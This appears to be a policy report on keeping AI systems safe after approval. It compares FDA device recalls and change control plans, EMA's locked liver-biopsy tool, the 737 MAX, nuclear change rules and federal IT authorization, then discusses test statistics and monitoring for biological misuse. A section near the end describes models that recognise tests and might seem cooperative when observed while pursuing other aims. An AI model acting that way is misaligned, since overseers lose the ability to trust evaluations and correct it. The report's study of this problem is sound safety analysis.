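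Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a removal from use. Wrong diagnoses or measurements led to 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. When the study ended, 108 recalls were unresolved.

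Recalled devices with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for recalled devices with some validation. After adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty, devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

A second study makes that link less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which had recalls, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference. The US health department also told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the figures in the earlier study.

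Recalls depend on how many people use a device as well as on how good it is. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee, Kramer and colleagues studied but had 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Or their devices may be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

The early recalls support a stricter first test more than annual renewal, because problems that surface in the first year were probably present at clearance. Lee, Kramer and colleagues would accept either prospective testing or clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, a co-author, said in a press release quoted by Optometry Times (2025) that regulators should require proper human studies first or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". Approvals that expire get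 a useful device to patients sooner, but the device is then tested on those patients.

An estimated 92% of the AI devices had no recall in their first five years. That is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed a fault, and some software errors are much harder to notice and report than a broken pump. For example, a program might miss a small tumour on a scan, and the radiologist, trusting the program, might miss it too. Another doctor who finds the tumour a year later may not know that software read the first scan, and so may not report the error.

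Incident reports may still give some warning. Ren, Fraser and Caiani found that devices flagged by a tool that tracks safety problems after sale had about four times the recall rate of others, with a plausible range of 1.01 to 13.1 times. Devices with reports of incorrect use also seemed to be recalled more often, though the range was again wide. If that link holds up, testing the software alone would miss the danger that comes from incorrect use.

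### A sepsis model that did worse elsewhere

The best-known case of medical software performing worse in hospitals than its developer claimed involves a product that never went through FDA review. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays. They measured how often it gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

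This case is old, and developers have since changed their models, but the problem it exposed remains. A March 2025 review cited by Healthcare Brew found that AI programs that perform well before sale often do worse in varied real-world settings.

Neither case is clear evidence of drift. Nobody showed that the Michigan model had once worked well and then declined, and the patients, the records and the definition of sepsis may all have differed from those in the developer's tests from the first day. A hospital can catch such a mismatch by testing the software on its own past patients before switching it on, but catching drift requires continued checks afterwards. For a laboratory that buys a certified model, the local test is probably more urgent than the later checks.

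American regulators are still working out how to check AI medical devices after approval. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public for ways to measure how these devices perform in use. Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to monitor them, according to the Congressional Research Service. *AI as health care*, a review of FDA policy by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the agency's priorities for 2026.

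### How a change control plan works

The FDA usually assesses a device at one point in time and requires a new application for a significant change. That would be slow for software whose maker wants to retrain it every few months. Since the law changed in 2022, a maker can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again.

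The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps them. The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. Retraining on data from more patients in the same population may qualify, and so may adding support for another brand of scanner. The maker also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

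The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The maker has to keep the test data away from the people and software doing the training. The protocol also sets the pass mark in advance. The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will control those risks.

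One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA's example uses letters instead of numbers, so the figures here are invented. The original software detects 90% of emergencies, and the plan allows a new version's detection rate to be at most two percentage points lower. Because every test has some statistical uncertainty, even the largest plausible drop must be within that limit.

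| Proposed update | Test result | Can the maker release it under the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| A: retrained on more patients | Detects 89.5%; plausible difference from the original −1.5 to +0.5 points; false alarms fall from 20% to 15% | Yes |
| B: the same update, tested on about a sixth as many patients | Detects 89.5%; plausible difference −3 to +2 points | No, because the loss could exceed two points |
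| C: a further update, after A | Detects 88.5%; plausible difference −1.9 to −0.1 points from A, but −2.5 to −0.5 from the original | No, although it would pass against A alone |
| D: a version that also predicts emergencies before they begin | Same detection and false alarms as the original | No, because the plan did not cover prediction |

Update C shows why the FDA wants makers to compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one. If makers compared it only with the previous version, a device could lose a point at every update and still pass each time.

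The maker can't release Update D without applying again, even though it might help patients, because predicting an emergency is a new medical claim and the plan contains no method for testing it. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker of ventilator software makes exactly the change it planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. That change probably needs a new application too.

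When an update fails its test, the maker must record the failure and leave the update out. The maker can repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Without this limit, a maker could keep testing a bad update until it passed by luck. A maker who departs from the plan and releases the update anyway is generally selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

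A change control plan keeps part of an approval current without repeating all of it, which addresses the complaint that ongoing certification would delay every improvement. But few companies have tried it. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had an authorised plan. In the FDA's databases, 72% of the plans showed all four elements the researchers looked for, including a plan for notifying users.

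The researchers call the low uptake a missed opportunity and say that the barriers are unidentified. Some makers may find the plan too much work, and others may not want to retrain a model that already sells well. There are few plans and most are recent, so it is too early to say whether devices that change under a plan are as safe as those that stay the same.

### A locked tool for reading liver biopsies

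The case closest to scientific research comes from trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Researchers judge whether a drug works partly by comparing small samples of liver tissue from before and after treatment. Pathologists often disagree about how to score the samples, so trials commonly have two pathologists read each sample and a third settle disagreements.

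In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted an AI tool called AIM-NASH as an aid to this work. Its maker, PathAI, trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, according to the agency's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*. The tool proposes scores, and a single pathologist accepts or rejects each one. Drug companies can use the results as evidence when they apply for approval.

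The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes a much stricter first test than most AI devices face. PathAI set the pass marks for its tool in advance and tested it on samples held back from training. It then compared the scores from the tool and from individual pathologists with the verdict of the usual panel. The tool did no worse than the pathologists on fat and scarring, and better on inflammation and on swollen liver cells, where human readers disagree most. The agency limited the tool's use to clinical trials and to one model of slide scanner.

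The qualification is valid only for the tool in its "locked" state. If PathAI makes a minor change, every drug company that has used the tool in its later trials must document the change when it applies for approval. A major change, such as retraining on a relevant amount of new data, requires new validation, and the EMA may have to qualify the tool again. The agency encourages PathAI to improve the tool but acknowledges that it has no procedure for amending a qualification. It has no equivalent of the FDA's change control plan, which would let PathAI agree in advance on the tests for a planned update.

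Locking the tool, including its errors, makes it easier to trust comparisons between biopsies taken at different times in a trial. Suppose a patient has one biopsy on joining and another 18 months later. If PathAI had updated the tool in between, a better score on the second biopsy could reflect the drug or the new software, and the drug company would struggle to separate them. The company could run the new version on all the old slides, but it would have to redo part of its analysis after each update.

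### Draft rules for drug evidence and drug factories

Drug companies also use AI to produce other evidence for regulators. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on deciding whether such evidence is credible. A company would first state the question it wants to answer and what part the model plays in answering it. It would then judge the risk by how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more testing the company would have to plan, carry out and document before deciding whether the model is good enough.

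In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and the company proposes using a model to identify low-risk patients who can go home instead of staying under observation. If the decision is based on the model alone, the model is high-risk. The model would have less influence if the decision also drew on a doctor's examination and a blood test, so the company could justify testing it less rigorously.

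Under the draft, a company that keeps using a model, for example to check how full its vials are, should also monitor the model's performance, retest it after changes that could matter, and keep a plan for doing so. But the draft excludes drug discovery, including models that only suggest which molecules to make, presumably because later experiments will test the molecules. That reasoning applies to a model's errors, but not to the possibility that somebody will ask it for a poison.

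European officials have proposed stricter rules for AI used in making medicines. In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patients' safety, the quality of a medicine or the integrity of data, the draft would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It would exclude models that keep learning and large language models from these uses. They could still help with less important tasks if a qualified person checked the results.

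The draft's preference for fixed models has a practical basis. If a locked model wrongly passes a contaminated vial, engineers can rerun the same image, reproduce the mistake and test whether a repair works. They can't do that reliably if the model has changed since the mistake. Inspectors' test results also still describe a locked model in use, because it hasn't changed since they tested it.

Under the draft, a manufacturer would still have to monitor a locked model's performance and check whether new inputs resemble those in the original test. After any change to the model, the system or the manufacturing process, it would have to retest the model or justify not doing so. Even a new supplier of glass vials could trigger this, since the glass might reflect light differently. Locking the model makes these checks easier because fewer things can change, but known faults stay in place until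 the manufacturer has validated a replacement.

### General models and misuse

These examples apply well to narrow scientific systems. A model that predicts a drug's level in the blood, or wear in a reactor pump, has a defined task, and engineers can eventually compare its predictions with measurements. Its owner can lock it, test it locally, write a plan for retraining and stop using it if the results get worse.

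The FDA's system for regulating devices suits general language models poorly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency doesn't appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI (models that produce text or images), although in March 2026 it gave one such product for patients a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review. Changes made under a change control plan also have to keep a device within its intended use, and the FDA considers most changes to that use too difficult to assess in advance. The maker of a protein-design assistant might plan for retraining on new protein data, but could hardly list the abilities that the next version of another developer's language model will bring.

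A laboratory can still use part of the method. It could fix one version of a language model, limit it to a few tasks and write down in advance which tests a replacement must pass. If the developer withdraws the old version before the new one passes, the laboratory has to stop those tasks or do them another way. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would let the laboratory keep the old version, but it would lose the developer's monitoring.

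Evidence from medicine is much less useful for understanding misuse. The harms that Downing and colleagues counted came to light largely because patients fell ill and doctors had every reason to report it, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack will want to hide it. A recall also cannot help once an attacker has the dangerous information, and the recall studies of AI devices do not examine whether a device gives information to the wrong person.

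Medicine's one large experience of misuse is with opioid painkillers. Trials of patients who took the drugs as prescribed could not show how many people would crush the tablets to get a stronger dose, or sell them. Regulators later added warnings and restrictions, and one manufacturer made its tablets harder to crush, but by then many people had become addicted or died. Still, the harm grew over years, and doctors could see it growing. Regulators would have far less time to respond to an epidemic started with the help of AI.

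## Can changes be controlled without starting again? Aviation, nuclear power and government computing

Long before the FDA introduced change control plans, aircraft makers, nuclear operators and government computer departments were changing approved systems without repeating the whole approval. Their experience helps show when this is safe.

### How an aircraft stays certified

An aviation authority approves the design of an airliner by issuing a type certificate. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this after the manufacturer shows, through analysis and testing, that the design meets the agency's safety requirements. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require.

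A type certificate has no expiry date. Safety after approval depends on "continued airworthiness": manufacturers and airlines report faults, and the authority assesses the danger. If it finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design may share, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft, or to fly it differently. Aviation therefore combines a strict first test with conditions that continue for as long as the aircraft flies.

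An aircraft manufacturer that changes a design can apply to amend the existing certificate. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, it must assess the changed parts and anything they affect, but not the rest of the aircraft. Boeing obtained the first 737 certificate in 1967 and was still amending it 50 years later, when the FAA approved the 737 MAX.

The system as a whole has a very good safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The review panel, drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, met because of two fatal crashes involving the MAX.

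### The software that changed during certification

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing first designed it for fairly high speeds and told the FAA that it would rarely activate, so the FAA did not review it in detail.

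Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and in 2016 made it more powerful in some conditions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), government auditors found that Boeing had sent the FAA no documents detailing the increase. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

Boeing did reassess the danger after the change. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how pilots in a simulator responded to an unwanted MCAS activation. Boeing kept its original hazard rating of "major", two levels below "catastrophic". But the simulation reproduced only the movement of the stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled. It left out the sensor fault that could cause this movement and the cockpit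 alarms that the fault would also set off.

The rating also depended on pilots reacting quickly. The revised assessment concluded that the failure would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's assumptions had not been adequately reviewed and that the safety assessments did not consistently reflect the changes to MCAS.

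So part of the reassessment was missing, and repeating the rest would not have helped, because the simulation was too narrow.

### Two crashes and a grounding

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in one six-minute period. The pilots counteracted all but the last few of these pushes. All 189 people on board died.

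A different crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They eventually switched off the motor that moved the stabilizer, flew on by hand and landed safely. The captain told an engineer about several of the alerts, but the aircraft went back into service.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA told pilots in an emergency airworthiness directive to follow a revised procedure if they saw certain signs. This was an interim measure while Boeing worked on the software. It was quick, but it still relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond in time.

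On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Its crew had discussed the switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. The flight data suggest that the power was back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB found that on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

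The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, once satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link with the first. The aircraft stayed out of service in the US for 20 months. The FAA (2020) reports that more than 40 staff worked full time on the review and that the agency spent over 60,000 hours on it.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, to act only once each time they detected too steep an angle, and to leave the pilots enough control to recover. It also revised the pilots' procedures and training. While reviewing the system as a whole, Boeing and the FAA found another fault, in the flight control computer. It was extremely unlikely to occur but would have required quick action from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor to detect the fault and shut off the faulty command. Neither crash had involved this fault, and a review limited to MCAS's role in them could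 easily have missed it.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. The rule worked for separate changes, but not for their cumulative effects, their interactions or their demands on pilots. The panel recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its crew, with more analysis for more important changes. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* also called for updating the rule, and the office still lists that recommendation as open.

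Change control also depends on what the company tells the regulator. The FAA had delegated many approvals for the MAX to Boeing employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* found several cases in which these employees did not pass on important safety information because no rule required them to. An AI company that classified its own updates could leave its regulator uninformed in the same way.

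### Locked and learning AI in aircraft

The FAA's August 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates AI into "learned" models, which are locked, and "learning" models, which keep changing in operation.

The FAA expects to use its existing system for learned AI. The developer would test the model across the full range of conditions it is likely to meet, and the aircraft's normal safety monitoring would cover it in service. The developer could collect flight data and train a new version, but each version would need its own safety assurance before use. The FAA accepts that this limits how often a developer can update a model.

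Even a fixed model is hard to certify. Aviation engineers normally trace each part of a program back to a requirement to explain why it is there. They cannot do this for the thousands of numbers a neural network learns from data. The FAA therefore considers its current software guidance inadequate for learned AI, and suggests extensive stress testing as part of the answer. It wants companies to start with less dangerous uses, such as small drones and experimental aircraft.

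Certifying AI that keeps learning in flight is further off. Nobody could approve each version of such a model, so the FAA would have to assess the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research problem and says such systems may need new regulations for active monitoring or "recurrent certification".

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use) in its framework for AI. It published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 applying the framework to particular areas of aviation. The work builds on EASA's earlier guidance for machine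 learning, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. That guidance covers models that developers freeze before approval and defers the question of models that keep learning in service.

### Changes that a nuclear operator can make alone

A US nuclear plant operates under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A safety report describes the plant, the accidents it might have and how its equipment would limit the damage. The operator has to keep this report up to date, so it provides a baseline for judging changes.

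Under the regulation 10 CFR 50.59, the operator can change the plant or procedures described in the report without asking the NRC first if the change passes eight tests and does not alter the technical specifications attached to the licence. Four tests rule out changes that cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident already in the report, the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two more rule out changes that make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from those in the report. The last two protect the limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material and the methods used in the safety calculations.

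The industry has written guidance on what "minimal" means, and the NRC has endorsed it. Where engineers can calculate the numbers, an accident's frequency should rise by less than 10%, and the likelihood of a malfunction should stay below twice its previous level. The calculated radiation dose from an accident can rise by at most a tenth of the gap between its current value and the legal limit, and it must stay within the NRC's guideline for that type of accident.

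Suppose a nuclear plant's safety report covers an accident in which workers drop a fuel assembly while refuelling. The calculated dose to someone at the site boundary is 3 rem (a unit of radiation dose). The legal limit is 25 rem, and the NRC's guideline for this accident is 6.3 rem. The operator wants to change the ventilation, which would raise the calculated dose to 4.5 rem.

The gap between 3 and 25 is 22 rem, so the largest increase that counts as minimal is 2.2 rem. The change adds 1.5 rem and stays below the guideline, so it passes this test. If it also passes the other seven, the operator can go ahead. The operator must keep a written evaluation, which NRC inspectors can check, and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years.

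The next year, the operator proposes another change, which would raise the dose from 4.5 to 6.4 rem. The increase of 1.9 rem is less than 2.05 rem, a tenth of the remaining gap, but the total exceeds the guideline of 6.3 rem, so the operator needs the NRC's approval. The guideline stops a series of small changes from adding up to a large one, at least for dangers that engineers can express as a dose.

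The tests for new dangers matter more for software. If an operator replaces two separate analogue controllers with digital ones that run the same program, each new controller may be more reliable than the old one, but a single programming error could disable both. If the safety report assumed that only one would fail, the result would differ from anything in the report, and the operator would need approval even if failures had become rarer. Two laboratory systems built on the same language model could also share a weakness.

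The rule can still fail if an operator underestimates a change. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant largely under 50.59, but its evaluation did not deal adequately with all the differences between the old and new generators. In January 2012, after less than a year of use, a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes. The leak was small and hurt nobody, but the company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed chances to find weaknesses in the company's evaluation.

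### Ten-year reviews and constant inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends a periodic safety review of each nuclear plant about every ten years, in addition to the control of individual changes. The operator examines the whole plant, including its ageing, its staff and the effect of all the changes since the last review. It also compares the plant with modern standards and decides which improvements are reasonable. France and the United Kingdom use such reviews.

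The US does not require ten-year safety reviews of nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every operating plant, tracks the plant's performance and can impose new requirements when it learns of a danger. It issues an initial licence for up to 40 years and can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. The renewal review focuses on whether the operator can manage ageing equipment and does not reopen the whole safety case. NRC officials have long argued that continuous oversight makes a ten-year review unnecessary.

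Both approaches have gaps. A resident inspector can notice a leaking valve the same week, whereas the next ten-year review might be eight years away. But an inspector who checks a plant against its existing licence may never ask whether the licence itself is out of date. For AI, the equivalent of the ten-year review would re-examine the whole configured system with new tests, and it would have to happen much more often. A May 2025 executive order told the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so details of the US system may soon change.

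Nuclear regulators have begun to apply these ideas to AI. In September 2024 the US, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear work. The regulators would base scrutiny on how serious a failure would be and how much the AI can do without a person, and they want developers to manage a system over its whole life. A review for the NRC the same year found that existing guidance did not fully cover AI. Staff at California's Diablo Canyon plant have started using generative AI to search technical documents, where a person can check the source before acting.

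The test of a minimal increase would be hard to apply to AI that controls safety equipment, because an operator who doesn't know how often a model fails cannot show that an update has raised its failure rate by less than a factor of two. The test is easier to apply to a model that only predicts pump wear, and the operator can keep doing ordinary inspections as a backup.

### From three-year paperwork to ongoing authorization

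US government agencies also have to approve their computer systems. A senior official reviews the security evidence, accepts the remaining risk and signs an authorization to operate. For many years, federal policy required agencies to repeat this at least every three years. Staff assembled large files of evidence that could be out of date within weeks, since people constantly install new software and attackers constantly find new weaknesses. The State Department spent $133 million over six years on about 95,000 pages of such files for some 150 systems.

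The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed an alternative called ongoing authorization in guidance published from 2010 onwards. A system first needs an ordinary authorization and a working monitoring programme. The official then receives regular information about the system's security and decides whether the risk is still acceptable, with no fixed three-year deadline. Some reviews are scheduled, while others follow an event such as a serious incident, a major change or a new threat. If the risk becomes too great, the official can demand repairs, require a new authorization or shut the system down.

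FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, works similarly. An independent assessor tests a service before its first authorization. Under FedRAMP's established rules, the provider then scans for weaknesses and reports every month, and an assessor retests part of the system every year. The provider normally has 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness. In 2025, to reduce delays, FedRAMP began letting providers make many significant changes without prior approval, provided they notify customers. Changes that transform the service require more notice. This approach depends on customers reading the notices and acting on them.

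The State Department also provides some of the best evidence that monitoring can help. It began scoring its offices on known weaknesses, such as missing software updates, and showing managers how they compared. By the department's own measure, risk fell by about 90% within a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the system in 2011. It found that the scores had helped staff identify and prioritise weaknesses but covered only Windows computers. Attackers could still exploit weaknesses in other equipment on the network, which the system did not measure.

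Later audits found similar problems. In 2020 the GAO examined a government-wide monitoring programme at three agencies, including the FAA. Officials said the programme had made them more aware of what was on their networks, but none of the three agencies had fully met its key requirements, and the tools could not give an accurate count of their hardware. An earlier GAO audit found that 15 of 24 agencies did not always use FedRAMP to authorise cloud services. Four agencies it examined more closely had incomplete security documents.

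These audits measured whether agencies followed the process and knew about their weaknesses, not how many break-ins the monitoring prevented, which would be much harder to measure. Agencies did find and repair weaknesses through the monitoring, but nobody has shown that ongoing authorization leads to fewer successful attacks than the three-year system did.

Monitoring can miss a malicious change for months. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to a network management program from SolarWinds, and several federal agencies installed them. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, so they looked legitimate. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the attack in December, most of a year after customers had begun installing the updates. The government then ordered agencies to disconnect the affected software by noon the next day.

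### What carries over to AI

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Government computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | A design, then each aircraft | One plant, as its safety report describes it | A computer system or cloud service in a stated setting |
| What triggers a review | Design changes, fault reports and accidents | Changes that fail a 50.59 test, inspection findings and licence renewal; outside the US, often a ten-year review | Major changes, incidents, new threats and monitoring results |
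| Who decides | The aviation authority, which delegates many findings to the manufacturer | The operator for small changes and the regulator for larger ones | A senior official in the agency that uses the system |
| How fast a product can be withdrawn | The FAA grounded the MAX within three days of the second crash, but over four months after the first | Operators must often shut down within hours if essential safety equipment fails; the regulator can also order a shutdown | Agencies had about a day to disconnect SolarWinds software |

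Unlike the developers of many AI systems, aviation and nuclear engineers can start from long lists of known failures, such as a broken sensor or a burst pipe, and ask how a change would affect each one. The MAX shows that this can go wrong even for a familiar component. Nobody has a comparable list for a general language model, so there may be no reliable way to tell whether an update makes a new type of accident possible.

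They also have few operators, who are easy to find. When the FAA grounded the MAX, fewer than 400 were in service, all registered to known owners. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off every customer even faster than a regulator can ground a fleet. It is harder to find out how each laboratory has connected the model to its tools, which matters because the same fault may be harmless in one laboratory and dangerous in another.

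Aircraft certification is slow compared with the pace of change in AI models. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in 2012 and received it almost five years later. The aircraft was later grounded for 20 months, long enough that the top model on Epoch AI's index of language models would change about twelve times. If a supplier withdraws a model, a laboratory may have only a few months to complete a full review of the replacement.

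Government computing is closer to AI than aviation or nuclear power is, because its software changes often and its adversaries adapt. But much of its monitoring only checks for weaknesses that have already been published. Scanning software can easily reveal a missing update, but not who is misusing a model.

Controlling changes one at a time therefore suits some parts of a scientific AI system better than others. The limits on a laboratory robot, the list of people with access and the rules in the screening software can have a written baseline, much like a nuclear safety report. An engineer can say what a change to one of them will affect, then test those effects. The same is true of a locked model with a single measurable task. Replacing the language model that plans the experiments is more like the change to MCAS, because it can alter how every other part behaves. After such a replacement,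 the laboratory should retest the whole system, with some deliberate failures and with the people who will have to notice them.

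## Do tests predict behaviour, and does monitoring catch harm in time? Advanced AI and biology

A system can pass every test and still fail in use. After *n* tests without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 tests, that limit is one in 1,000. A protein-design service that passed all 3,000 and then handled 200,000 requests could still get about 200 wrong. The true number may be much lower, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in 200,000 requests would take about 600,000 tests without a failure.

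These figures assume independent, realistic tests. An assessor who asks 100 questions 30 times each gets much less evidence than one who asks 3,000 different questions. If all the questions concern well-studied enzymes, the result doesn't cover the unfamiliar proteins that researchers most want help with.

Clean test results are less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can keep trying after a refusal. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A developer can close the account of someone who keeps trying, but it has to monitor use to notice the attempts.

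### How much harm a delay allows

Monitoring has to catch the faults that tests miss. Suppose a fault causes one harmful event in every 10,000 uses. A developer who ran 3,000 realistic tests before release would have a 74% chance of seeing no sign of it. If scientists then use the system 2,000 times a day and staff take 30 days to discover the fault, the system will handle 60,000 requests in that time, and about six harmful events will occur.

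| Time to discovery | Expected harmful events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2 | 18% |
| 7 days | 1.4 | 75% |
| 30 days | 6 | 99.8% |
| 84 days | 17 | Almost certain |

Six events are tolerable if each is a spoiled plate of samples or a wrong prediction that the next experiment corrects, but not if any one of them could start an epidemic. Faster discovery would help less than it appears to in the table, because a monitor that detects harm only after it occurs can prevent only the second event and later ones. To prevent the first, a monitor has to stop the system before the system answers or acts.

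Developers monitor AI systems both during use and afterwards. Anthropic's risk report lists "real-time classifier guards" and "offline monitoring" among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers are smaller models that check requests and answers as they pass, while offline monitoring examines them later. A classifier can prevent a first harmful event, though it can also miss one.

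### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues note that this raises the suspicion that such models behave differently in ordinary use. They cite other researchers' warnings that a model could appear cooperative under observation and pursue other aims when detection seemed unlikely.

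A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so evaluators have to measure recognition and any change in behaviour separately.

If both occur, they can greatly weaken the evidence. If a model recognised 90% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, only 300 of the 3,000 clean tests would be evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The upper limit on its failure rate would then rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100, which would allow up to 2,000 failures in 200,000 requests. If the model recognised every test, the tests would provide no evidence about its ordinary behaviour, however many were run.

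The problem hardly affects a locked program that takes in a chemical structure and returns a number. It matters most for agents, which gather information about their surroundings and plan several steps ahead, and for questions about conduct, such as whether an agent will stay within its permissions. Evaluators can make their tests more like real work, for example by basing them on records of past use. They can also compare a model's test results with its behaviour after release, and Rao and colleagues recommend using this comparison to improve the tests. The comparison would reveal a difference in visible errors, but not a difference in behaviour that was rare and went unnoticed.

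Outsiders can't judge how realistic the US government's tests of advanced models are. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework by early August but still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biological risk is also hard to judge from a model's answers on a screen, because making a virus takes manual skill, equipment and patience. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, points out that evaluators can't test the whole process because they can't have someone build a weapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested OpenAI's Astra, adds that detecting a jump in biological ability would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments.

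Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they had to produce was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to a group that had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off. Participants received only safety training, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

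After eight weeks, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) had completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. AI could plausibly have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

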